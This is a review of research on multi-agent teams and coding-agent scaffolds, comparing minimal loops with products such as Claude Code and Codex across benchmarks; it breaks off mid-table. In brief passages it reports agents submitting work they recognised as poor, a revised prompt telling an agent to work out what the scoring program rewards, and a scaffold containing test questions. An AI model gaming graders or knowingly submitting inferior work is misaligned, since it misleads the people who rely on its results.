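A team of agents makes sense when information has to stay apart, for instance because it belongs to different organisations. When all the information can go in one prompt, a single call is by far the better option. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a puzzle in which five agents all saw four clues that pointed to a wrong answer, and each also saw two of the six clues that pointed to the right one. Debate solved 18.2% of the puzzles, while a vote among agents that never communicated solved 1.0% with nearly the same number of tokens. Communication therefore helped, but debate still did worse than guessing among the four options, which would have solved 25%. In only 6% of the puzzles did every agent mention all its private clues. A single call given all the clues solved 92.5%, using about a thirtieth of the tokens.

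Another reason to divide work among agents is that one agent's context can fill up. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) compare giving the whole budget to one agent ("scaling up") with spreading it over many ("scaling out"). They prove that if one agent could read every report in full, no hierarchy of agents could do better than the best central decision. Hierarchies become useful because context is limited. An agent that can read 100,000 tokens has room for 100 reports of 1,000 tokens each, and if there are more, other agents must combine some of them first.

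Each layer of combining can strengthen a weak signal or wash it out. For yes-or-no questions decided by majority vote in groups of b, the layer multiplies a small edge over chance by

α = γ(ρ + (1 − ρ)g)

Here γ is the share of the signal that survives being written as a message, and ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. The factor g is the boost a majority vote would give if errors were independent, which is 1.875 for groups of five. With γ at 0.9 and ρ at 0.2, α is 1.53, so each layer increases the edge by about half. If the agents mostly make the same mistakes, with ρ at 0.8, α falls to 1.06 and a layer adds almost nothing. If messages also lose more of the signal, with γ at 0.8, α is 0.94 and each layer makes the decision worse.

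A team that improves with size may still be a poor use of the budget, because a single agent also improves with more computation. Liu and colleagues assume that the single agent's edge grows as the budget to the power β. The team's edge grows as the number of agents to the power s = log α / log b, so adding agents can be the better use of the budget only if s is greater than β. In the favourable example, s is about 0.26. Ten times as many agents would then multiply the team's edge by 1.8, so a team is worth considering only if ten times the computation multiplies a single agent's edge by less than that. Both kinds of growth eventually level off. Liu and colleagues tested the theory in simulations that share its assumptions, not with language models, so it is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting results.

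The theory implies that agents should make different mistakes, and combining different models is an obvious way to achieve this. In an exploratory run for *PACE*, mixing Llama with another small model reduced the correlation between errors, but the vote improved by only 0.3 points. A reliable check is probably more valuable, but a fair comparison would give a single agent the same check.

Work that splits into separate subtasks is often also urgent, and several agents can finish it sooner. Ten independent one-hour jobs take one agent ten hours, but ten agents can finish them in a little over one. This doesn't reduce the total budget needed, and planning and merging add some overhead. Most of the studies above measure accuracy for a given number of tokens or calls, so they don't capture the time saved. Debate saves less time because each round has to wait for the previous one, whereas independent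 samples can all run at once.

### The agent teams behind the mathematics of 2026

Several mathematical results from 2026 seem to count against the sceptics, since large teams of agents produced them. *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), a Live Science article, reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher.

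These projects show that large teams can complete very difficult work while staying coordinated, which the small experiments on multiple-choice questions could not have shown. They also show how much time a large team can save. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century.

Crediting the organisation of the team would take a second run with the same model and budget but a different arrangement of agents. For Navier–Stokes, the natural comparison is 10,000 agents working independently, with a proof checker to recognise any success. One success among thousands of attempts would be enough, but the proof may be too long for any one agent to finish, in which case the agents would have to share partial results. We can't tell which is true from the number of agents and the hours they took. The source of the method is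 also in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Mathematicians had already published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the task was to write it in a form that a computer could check. Such a proof breaks into many smaller statements that Lean can verify separately. One agent with good notes might have worked through them in turn at a similar cost, but over a much longer time. In a 2025 article on its research tool, which Tran and Kiela cite, Anthropic itself attributed much of the advantage of multi-agent systems to extra computation. *WybeCoder* did compare a sequential agent with several agents, using the same models on far smaller proofs, and the sequential agent did better with three of the four models.

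## Minimal loops against full-featured agents

Most of the experiments so far tested research scaffolds on short questions, simple games or small proofs. Programmers use products such as Claude Code and Codex, which are far more heavily engineered and often do work that would take a person hours. If elaborate scaffolds beat simple loops, they should do so on long practical tasks like these, with models strong enough to use the extra features.

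### From Agentless to mini-SWE-agent

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from Python projects. The agent edits a copy of the project, and the task counts as solved if the edited code passes the project's own tests. Three software developers reviewed each task for vague descriptions and unfair tests, according to Epoch AI's guide to the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "flawed", but faulty tasks should affect two scaffolds that use the same model about equally.

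Agentless, released in 2024, was an early challenge to elaborate scaffolds for code repair. It follows a fixed sequence, so the model never decides what to do next. The model finds the files and lines that need changing and writes several candidate repairs, then the scaffold uses tests to choose among them. The Agentless paper reported that it matched or outperformed the open-source agents of the time at low cost.

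A more recent example, mini-SWE-agent, is simple in a different way, because it leaves nearly every decision to the model. *DCAS* (2026), a paper on training models for coding scaffolds, describes it as about 100 lines long, with no planning phase. Its only tool is a shell, the command line programmers use to run programs and handle files. Its history is linear: each command and its output are added to the end of one record, which the model receives in full at every step. Nothing shortens the record, so a run stops if the record outgrows the context window. Claude Code, by contrast, has separate tools for searching and editing files, a long set of standing instructions, and automatic summaries of old history.

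### Scores for the same model

Published scores often don't show which approach is better, because the models differ too. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, quotes over 74% for mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified and 69.1% for the much larger Codex, but warns that the models differ. Guo and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.5 at 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in OpenHands, a larger open-source scaffold. That is a difference of four tasks. The 73.2% listed beside them is for an older model, Opus 4, and a reader who missed this could wrongly attribute a gap of about four points to the scaffold. SWE-bench's maintainers say that even results from the first and second versions of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable, because the second changed how the model issues commands.

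Liu and Han (2026) avoided these problems in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running seven models in the same three scaffolds: mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent with similar features to Claude Code. They also reran unchanged set-ups to see how much scores vary by chance. The table covers four of the models on 445 SWE-bench tasks, except for the Opus 5.5 row, which covers the 391 tasks completed in all three scaffolds. Cells with two figures show two runs.

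| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 78.2% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 82.9%, 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from 0.9 points behind to 1.2 points ahead. The interval is narrow enough to rule out an average advantage of much more than a point for these models.

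The average may hide a tendency for stronger models to make better use of a fuller scaffold. Claude Code led by 2.0 points with Opus 5.5 and by 1.6 with DeepSeek, the two strongest models, but trailed by 1.4 and 1.8 points with the two Qwen models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* also found that the most capable Anthropic model made better use of a fuller scaffold. But the differences in the scaffold's effect across the four models fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

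Most SWE-bench tasks are short, but Liu and Han thought the scaffold would matter most on long ones. They also ran all seven models on just the 45 tasks that reviewers had expected to take a programmer more than an hour. Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of them in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Across the seven models, Claude Code averaged 0.4 points more than mini-SWE-agent, well within the margin of error. Switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of these tasks, the same share as running the same scaffold again.

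A few pairings of model and scaffold did produce large gaps. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other scaffolds, apparently because some of its responses hit the output limit and OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 harder tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent over two runs. A developer who tested OpenCode with only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how well it works with the other.

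*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on 642 programming tasks, many of which require changes to several files. Three open-weight models were each tested in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi, a scaffold with separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. Two of the models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left almost no room for improvement. The weaker model, Inkling, solved 91.6% in OpenCode, 89.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 84.1% in Pi, so the biggest gap was between the two fuller scaffolds. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in the minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, as in Pi (2.6 million against 1.3 million).

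### Evidence that fuller scaffolds help

Fuller scaffolds do better on *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 284 coding tasks other than bug fixing. Agents answer questions about a large program, write tests for it, or reorganise its code without changing what it does. A model grades much of the work against requirements written by experienced engineers. Raghavendra and colleagues ran four models in both mini-SWE-agent and the scaffold made by each model's developer, three times per task.

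| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's own scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 43.5% (Codex) | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.8% | 34.9% (Claude Code) | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38.9% | 41.9% (Claude Code) | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.7% | 25.2% (Gemini CLI) | 1.5 |

Each score has a stated margin of error of about 3 points, so only the lead for GPT-5.4 is larger than chance would readily explain. The stated margins are probably too narrow, since they treat three attempts at one task as three separate tasks. Still, four leads in the same direction are harder to dismiss than one. Claude Code's lead with Opus 4.7 came mostly from reorganising code, where the model scored 48.6% in Claude Code and 38.6% in mini-SWE-agent. When writing tests, it scored higher in mini-SWE-agent, with 43.3% against 38.5%.

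These leads might come from tuning rather than elaborateness, because companies adapt their scaffolds to their own models. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested for an advantage from this tuning on 80 coding tasks, most of them from private company code that the models could not have seen. It compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's own agent software with deepagents, an open-source scaffold that works with many models. Anthropic's scaffold scored 1.25 points lower than deepagents with Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's scored 1.25 points higher with GPT-5.5. Neither difference was significant, but the interval for Opus runs from 10 points behind to 7.5 ahead, so Anthropic's scaffold could still have a fairly large advantage. With Opus, it trailed deepagents by 9 points on company code but led by 24 points on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the data and recommends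 a new experiment to test it.

### METR's test with Claude Code and Codex

In February 2026 METR compared scaffolds on tasks chosen to measure a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR normally uses its own general-purpose scaffolds for these measurements, and some people doubted the results because they expected Claude Code and Codex to do much better. The comparison involved four scaffolds:

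- ReAct is the simple loop with nothing added.
- Triframe adds several model calls before every action. An adviser suggests a strategy, several calls propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the one with the highest rating.
- Codex is a simple loop much like ReAct, but with a more sophisticated tool for editing files.
- Claude Code also has a simple loop at its centre, but the model can start helper agents to search the code or plan the next steps.

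Codex and Claude Code have much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Their developers have optimised them for particular model families, which METR has not done with ReAct or Triframe.

METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so it added Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Only the Opus pair compares a minimal loop with a fuller agent, because METR's own Triframe is more elaborate than Codex. Each model had the same token budget in both scaffolds, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. METR also reviewed tasks on which the commercial scaffolds had done much worse, looking for technical faults. The scoring program had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them.

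METR estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the results, with repetition, and redoing the calculation for each. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither had a clear lead. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which put Triframe ahead in about 85%. That leans towards the more elaborate scaffold but falls well short of statistical significance.

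Giving Opus 4.5 more tokens in Claude Code barely changed its preliminary time horizon. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens because the results had not clearly levelled off at 8 million.

The transcripts suggest why the extra features didn't help more. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, realised only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach. In another task, which limited queries to a function, Opus 4.5 several times used up most of them with a script that didn't print the answers. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help to a nonexistent user, such as saving its changes to the project's history.

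METR points out several limits. GPT-5-Codex, a related OpenAI model, might suit the Codex scaffold much better than GPT-5 does, though METR doubts it would more than double the time horizon. METR's adaptation of both products was still rough, and prompting the agents not to give up early might have improved their results moderately. The most important limit is that people mostly use these products interactively and can correct a bad plan after a minute. METR's agents worked alone, so the test could not measure the value of features that make such corrections easy.

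The choice of baseline may also have favoured METR's scaffolds slightly. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so each commercial product was compared with the stronger of METR's two scaffolds for that model. However, METR had seen no major improvement in earlier trials of Claude Code with two older models, or of Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

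### AI research and investment banking

Two studies tested scaffolds on even longer work, though neither included a minimal loop. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) gave agents 36 tasks in AI research and engineering, such as developing a model or speeding up a program, with 2 to 12 hours per task. Scores from 0 to 1 compared the agents' final result with a deliberately poor starting version and an expert's solution.

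Li and colleagues ran three models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the scaffold made by each model's own developer (for Claude Opus 4.7, this is Claude Code), with three attempts per task. On the best of the three attempts, a model's score differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds. Average scores varied more. Kimi-K2.7-Code averaged 0.055 higher in its developer's scaffold than in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.019 higher. Li and colleagues conclude that the scaffold mainly affects how consistently a model does its best work. By comparison, the average scores of the strongest and weakest of the seven models they tested in Claude Code differed by 0.237. The three models ranked in the same order in every scaffold.

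A preliminary follow-up suggests that general-purpose scaffolds leave room for improvement. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 study a weaker model's behaviour on three tasks and revise the instructions and automatic reminders in that model's scaffold. The new version told the agent to work out what the scoring program rewards, try a bigger change when progress stalls, and restore its best result before finishing. The revisions raised the average score by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type, but did not clearly improve it on other types.

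In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet or preparing slides for a client. Each task took human bankers five hours on average. A grading agent checked each result against about 150 criteria, weighted by importance. The table shows the percentage score, time and cost per task for three open-source scaffolds, one of which, Goose, doesn't report costs.

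| Model and scaffold | Score | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenHands | 53.0 | 11.7 | $2.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenCode | 53.2 | 11.7 | $2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Goose | 52.9 | 14.8 | not reported |
| GPT-5.2, OpenHands | 54.5 | 29.5 | $2.32 |
| GPT-5.2, OpenCode | 56.1 | 16.3 | $1.10 |
| GPT-5.2, Goose | 56.7 | 17.1 | not reported |

The choice of scaffold changed the score by 0.3 points with Opus 4.6 and 2.2 points with GPT-5.2, but with GPT-5.2, OpenHands cost more than twice as much as OpenCode and took almost twice as long. GPT-5.2 tended to write long scripts in OpenHands and then spend most of its time debugging them. In one Goose run, it made over 130 tool calls in 50 minutes, including repeated searches for the share prices of delisted companies. Adding bankers' conventions and formatting rules to the prompts significantly improved the results. This fits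 the sceptics' argument that agents gain more from information they lack than from added scaffolding.

Other reports of huge differences in token use need more caution. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, the scaffolds' success rates were within 8 percentage points of each other, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. With one of the models, Goose's figures imply only about 750 tokens per turn. That is implausibly low for an agent that sends its instructions and history with every call, so Goose probably counts tokens differently. Vats and Golev also say that differences in accounting are probably part of the explanation. The 1.4- to 1.8-fold gap between OpenCode and OpenHands is more believable.

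### Thirty-five releases of one coding agent

Developers keep adding to their scaffolds, so another test is whether newer versions of a scaffold do better than older ones with the same model. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. They ran each release twice on 50 SWE-bench tasks, always with the same copy of one open-weight Qwen model.

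The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, with no significant upward trend. The rank correlation between release order and success rate was 0.21 (p = 0.23), and one of the earliest releases had one of the highest success rates, 39%. But token use rose about 70%, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest. The instructions and tool descriptions had grown by 8%, and the model was taking 18% more turns, each of which resent the whole history. One release used 52% more tokens than the release from the day before and solved the same share of tasks.

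Some releases were probably better than others, despite the lack of a trend. When Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran a release twice, the two runs agreed on 87.7% of tasks. At that rate of agreement, chance alone would make the best and worst of 35 identical releases differ by about 10 points. The actual range was about 16 points, from 23% to 39%. Releases that consisted largely of new features also tended to have higher success rates. But the improvements didn't accumulate, perhaps because later changes undid them.

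The study covers only one product and one fairly weak model, and a modest upward trend could easily go undetected with 50 tasks. A ten-minute time limit may have penalised later versions for taking more steps. Some of the new code may also have been written for newer models, or for features that this benchmark doesn't test.

### How much the null results can show

A study with a wide margin of error can find no significant difference even when a real one exists. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference four times out of five. The smaller studies therefore can't rule out gains large enough to matter to a developer. METR's 50.7% shows that its two estimates were about equal, but it is a share of bootstrap samples and doesn't measure how large a true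 difference noise could have hidden.

Small differences can also matter near the top of the scale. If Claude Code's 2-point lead with Opus 5.5 is real, the model fails on 4.9% of tasks instead of 6.9%. A company would then have nearly 30% fewer failures to repair by hand.

Together, the comparisons make a large general advantage for the fuller scaffolds unlikely, at least on coding tasks that an agent does alone. Liu and Han's average is the strongest evidence for this, and *SWE Atlas* is the strongest sign that fuller scaffolds have an advantage of a few points on some kinds of work. The studies by Li and colleagues and by Lau and colleagues show only that several full-featured scaffolds perform similarly, which could be true even if all of them were much better than a minimal loop.

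The simple loops in these tests were also well made, with a working shell, clear instructions, a generous budget and error messages the model could use. These details matter a lot. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly, although the scaffold is still a simple loop. The null results therefore apply only to well-made loops. A loop with a faulty tool or too small a budget can fall far behind. The right pairing of model and scaffold can also make a big difference, as it did with Claude Code on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research.

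The additional code in a product can be useful even when scores are similar. *Harness Engineering* found that much of Codex's extra code protects the user's computer, displays the agent's progress and connects to other software. mini-SWE-agent runs commands without such protection by default, which is acceptable in a disposable test environment but risky on a company's own machines.

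## Cases where the scaffold changes the result a great deal

A good simple loop performs about as well as a full-featured product on coding tasks that an agent does alone. But some comparisons of the same model in two scaffolds show gaps of 30 points or more. These comparisons are the best evidence that scaffolds matter and that a scaffold's value depends on how well it fits the model and the task.

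### Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. It gives the agent a paper's code and data, and the agent has to get the code running and then answer questions about the results. The papers come from computer science, social science and medicine.

CORE-Bench's developers tested Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, their own scaffold for the benchmark, and it scored 42%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told them that the model did much better in Claude Code. They checked, and *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (December 2025) reports that it scored 78% there. After they corrected grading errors, the score rose to 95%.

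The change of scaffold explains only the rise from 42% to 78%, not the further rise to 95%. The grading program had rejected correct answers on eight tasks, for example because of tiny rounding differences, and a ninth task was impossible because its data was no longer online. CORE-Agent may have lost marks to the same errors, so comparing 95% with 42% would exaggerate the scaffold's effect.

The developers also gave results for three older or smaller models. The percentages correspond to 45 tasks.

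| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −4 |

With so few tasks, each difference has a margin of error of about 20 points. Only the gain for Opus 4.5 is clearly larger than chance would explain, and Opus 4.1 may not really do worse in Claude Code. But the contrast between the two models, 16 tasks gained against 4 lost, is too big to be just luck.

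Extra spending doesn't explain the gain. Running Opus 4.5 on the whole benchmark cost $87 in Claude Code and $169 in CORE-Agent, according to the leaderboard pages *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

The developers suggest two possible reasons, neither of which they tested. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. The two 4.5 models did gain the most, which fits the first explanation, though Sonnet 4 seems to have gained too. The second explanation is harder to reconcile with Opus 4.5's score of only 33% in a general-purpose scaffold that lacks those instructions. Both low-scoring scaffolds use the same software library, smolagents, so the problem may be something they share.

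Claude Code is the more elaborate product, but its extra features probably don't explain its 78% on CORE-Bench. METR found that the same model did not clearly do better in Claude Code than in a simple loop, though on different tasks. A simple loop with a working command line might also have scored close to 78%, but the developers reported no such run.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard compares

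CORE-Bench is one of the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor and colleagues designed to vary models, scaffolds and benchmarks separately. A developer wraps a scaffold in a single function that takes a task and returns an answer. The leaderboard's software then runs it on isolated virtual machines, records every model call and adds up the cost. The first study covered 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000.

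Most of the benchmarks have a scaffold specialised for them. Kapoor and colleagues built a "generalist" scaffold, with the same tools and prompts for every task, and compared it with the specialists. The specialist scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini and 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench. The generalist was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons.

SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Verified. Its specialist scaffold, SWE-agent, gives the model special commands for editing code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out the gaps between SWE-agent and the other scaffold for Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and o4-mini. The leaderboard page, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, also gives the total costs.

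| Model | SWE-agent | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% ($506) | 34% ($128) |
| GPT-5 | 46% ($163) | 12% ($58) |
| o4-mini, low effort | 54% ($259) | 6% ($87) |
| o4-mini, high effort | 50% ($248) | 2% ($32) |

These gaps of 34 to 48 points are far outside the margin of error of about 19 points, even though nearly all the entries are single runs. But SWE-agent also cost about three to eight times as much. Some of the generalist's low scores also seem to have causes other than a lack of ability. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Sonnet 4.5, scored 44% in the generalist for only $65. Elsewhere on the leaderboard, OpenAI's o3 has one entry with 46% and another with 0%, and the 0% run cost $586. A run that costs that much without solving a single task has probably hit a technical fault, such as an answer format that the scaffold or the grader can't handle.

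Faults of this kind are common. Kapoor and colleagues searched the logs from three other benchmarks and found that agents had met an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing software package, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. On one benchmark, the scaffold's instructions about what to do when no answer could be found conflicted with the test's. Faults can also inflate scores. A customer-service scaffold contained questions from the test, so Kapoor and colleagues dropped its results.

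On GAIA, the specialist, a web research agent called Open Deep Research, had no such advantage. The generalist with Claude Opus 4 ranked first on the leaderboard's *GAIA Benchmark* page, scoring 64.8% for $666. None of the 15 model settings on the *HF Open Deep Research* page reached the frontier of accuracy and cost. The effect of two web-browsing scaffolds also depended on the model, with Claude models doing better in one and OpenAI's models in the other.

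### Hundredfold differences in cost

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues at MIT analysed the leaderboard's data in 2026, plotting the accuracy that each scaffold's models reached at each level of cost. In the most extreme cases, a specialist scaffold matched the generalist's accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold per year, so switching to the specialist scaffold in those cases would be worth roughly two years of progress.

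Most of the differences were smaller and varied by benchmark. On a test of scientific data analysis, the specialist scaffold consistently made models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, switching to Open Deep Research did the same for some models but made others less accurate, more expensive or both.

Gundlach and colleagues also report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do. They began by converting each accuracy p to a "logit":

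logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

This stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 94% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. The analysis then had three steps:

1. They predicted each result's logit from the logarithm of its cost and from which benchmark it came from. This explained about 52% of the variation (an adjusted R² of 0.519).
2. They added the identity of the model and noted how much the explained share rose.
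3. They went back to step 1, added the identity of the scaffold instead, and found that the share rose by more.

The starting point in step 1 is necessary because most specialists run on only one benchmark. Without it, a scaffold could look good just because its benchmark was easy.

The method still favours scaffolds in some ways. Better models tend to cost more, so step 1 attributes some of their advantage to cost before the models are added. The logit scale also gives great weight to very low scores. A rise from 2% to 12% counts for more than one from 34% to 68%, so a few runs ruined by technical faults could greatly affect the result.

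The choice of baseline matters even more. Nearly all the comparisons between scaffolds on the same benchmark involve the generalist baseline. If it suits some models very badly, the regression will attribute a lot of variation to "the scaffold", even if all competent scaffolds perform alike. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that many of their results are relative to this baseline, and that a baseline without tools would have made the other scaffolds look far better. They describe the work as a first pass, in which Claude Opus did and reviewed the data analysis under their guidance.

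### A preregistered test on GAIA

A more controlled comparison is *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, by the independent researcher Jason Starace. Starace published the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. The study ran five models in a simple loop and in two structured scaffolds:

- Planner-actor-rater uses one call to plan, another to act, and a third to judge the answer or send it back.
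- Planner-then-executor writes one plan without any tools and then hands it to a fresh prompt to carry out.

The table shows accuracy on the 86 public Level 2 questions, with three attempts at each. An error in the connection to Anthropic's models cut off 314 of the study's runs, 242 of them on these questions. The main figures count those runs as wrong, and the figures in brackets leave them out.

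| Model | Simple loop | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% (51%) | 23% (25%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% (74%) | 60% (71%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% (84%) | 66% (82%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

The largest gap, for Opus, is 28 points if the failed runs are left out but 14 if they count as wrong. The true gap probably lies in between. Counting a technical failure as a wrong answer is unfair to the structured scaffolds. But the error arose when an agent tried to open certain web pages, so leaving those runs out may remove some of the harder questions.

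The simple loop also had different tools, with a web browser where the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Some of their lead may therefore come from better tools rather than from planning and rating. Starace had intended to let the models use their extended reasoning mode but left it off to save money. A written plan may partly replace the thinking a model would normally do in that mode, so the gap could be smaller in ordinary use.

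The two structured scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them gives cleaner evidence that the fit between model and scaffold matters. Haiku scored 20 points higher with the planner, actor and rater, while Gemini scored 11 points higher with the simpler plan-then-execute scaffold. Both differences are larger than chance would explain. For the other three models, the two scaffolds were within 5 points of each other.

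Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. Within the Claude family, that held on the easier Level 1 questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus (leaving out the failed runs). It did not hold on Level 2, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. One explanation is that strong models can do more, so a poor scaffold can lower their scores further. Another is that strong models score near the maximum on easy questions in any scaffold, which hides differences that harder questions reveal. The data are consistent with both. The prediction that a separate plan would help with questions about attached files also failed, though the test included only 16 such questions.

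The choice of scaffold hardly affected GPT-5.5's accuracy, which ranged from 81% to 85% on Level 1. Tool use differed much more. Averaged over the five models on Level 2, the simple loop made 22 tool calls per attempt, planner-actor-rater made 9 and planner-then-executor made 6. The simple loop also wrote the most text, so a larger budget does not explain the structured scaffolds' better results.

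### Five scaffolds on medical tasks

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five full-featured scaffolds, three times each, on 107 tasks. The tasks involve calculating clinical scores, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data, and handling insurance cases in a web browser. The design lets them divide the variation in average scores into four parts. Averaged over the four kinds of work, they are:

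- 58% from the model
- 12% from the scaffold
- 12% from the interaction between the two, meaning that a scaffold suits some models better than others
- 18% from differences between repeated runs

The scaffold mattered most for long patient histories, where the scaffold and the interaction together accounted for 40%. But the best scaffold clearly beat the runner-up in only 2 of 20 combinations of model and task type, both times Claude Code with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. GPT-OSS solved 26% of the browser tasks in Claude Code and at most 3% in the other four scaffolds.

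The scaffolds differed more in whether they produced an answer than in whether the answer was right. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, the share of runs that ended with an answer varied between scaffolds by up to 54 percentage points. With one model, the ZeroClaw scaffold hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs. On the questions that every scaffold answered, average scores differed by 2 to 6 points in eight of ten cases.

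Wang and colleagues built a simple loop with three additions, then removed the additions one at a time to find out which parts of a scaffold matter.

Summarizing old history made a large difference when the history would otherwise have exceeded the models' input limit. Without summaries, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's browser score fell by 39 points and GPT-OSS's by 17. Wang and colleagues had deliberately restricted the input to about 65,000 tokens so that the history would exceed it. With the models' normal limits, the product scaffolds summarized history in only 2 to 5% of runs.

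Planning helped one of the two models. Without a displayed plan, GPT-OSS gave up much earlier on the browser tasks and its score fell by 18 points, but Qwen3.6's score did not change.

The third test concerned access to tools, which some scaffolds hide behind a search function to keep the prompt short. Both models tended to find a tool this way and then call it directly by name, which the loop did not allow. On the calculation tasks, this tripled token use without improving the results. In a separate test, simplifying the scaffold in a product called Hermes by turning off its tool search raised Qwen3.6's score on 12 browser tasks from 17% to 50%.

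### When scaffolds matter more than models

Zhang and colleagues go further than Wang and colleagues, arguing that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model. They want every published agent score to come with a description of the scaffold, including its tools, retry rules and checks. They also want comparisons to either use one scaffold for all models or test every model in several scaffolds.

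Their own experiment tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice each. The minimal scaffold keeps the entire history, passes on raw error messages and doesn't retry when a tool fails. The improved one shortens the history, offers fewer tools, explains errors clearly and retries failed tool calls. The full one also checks each step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state.

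| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
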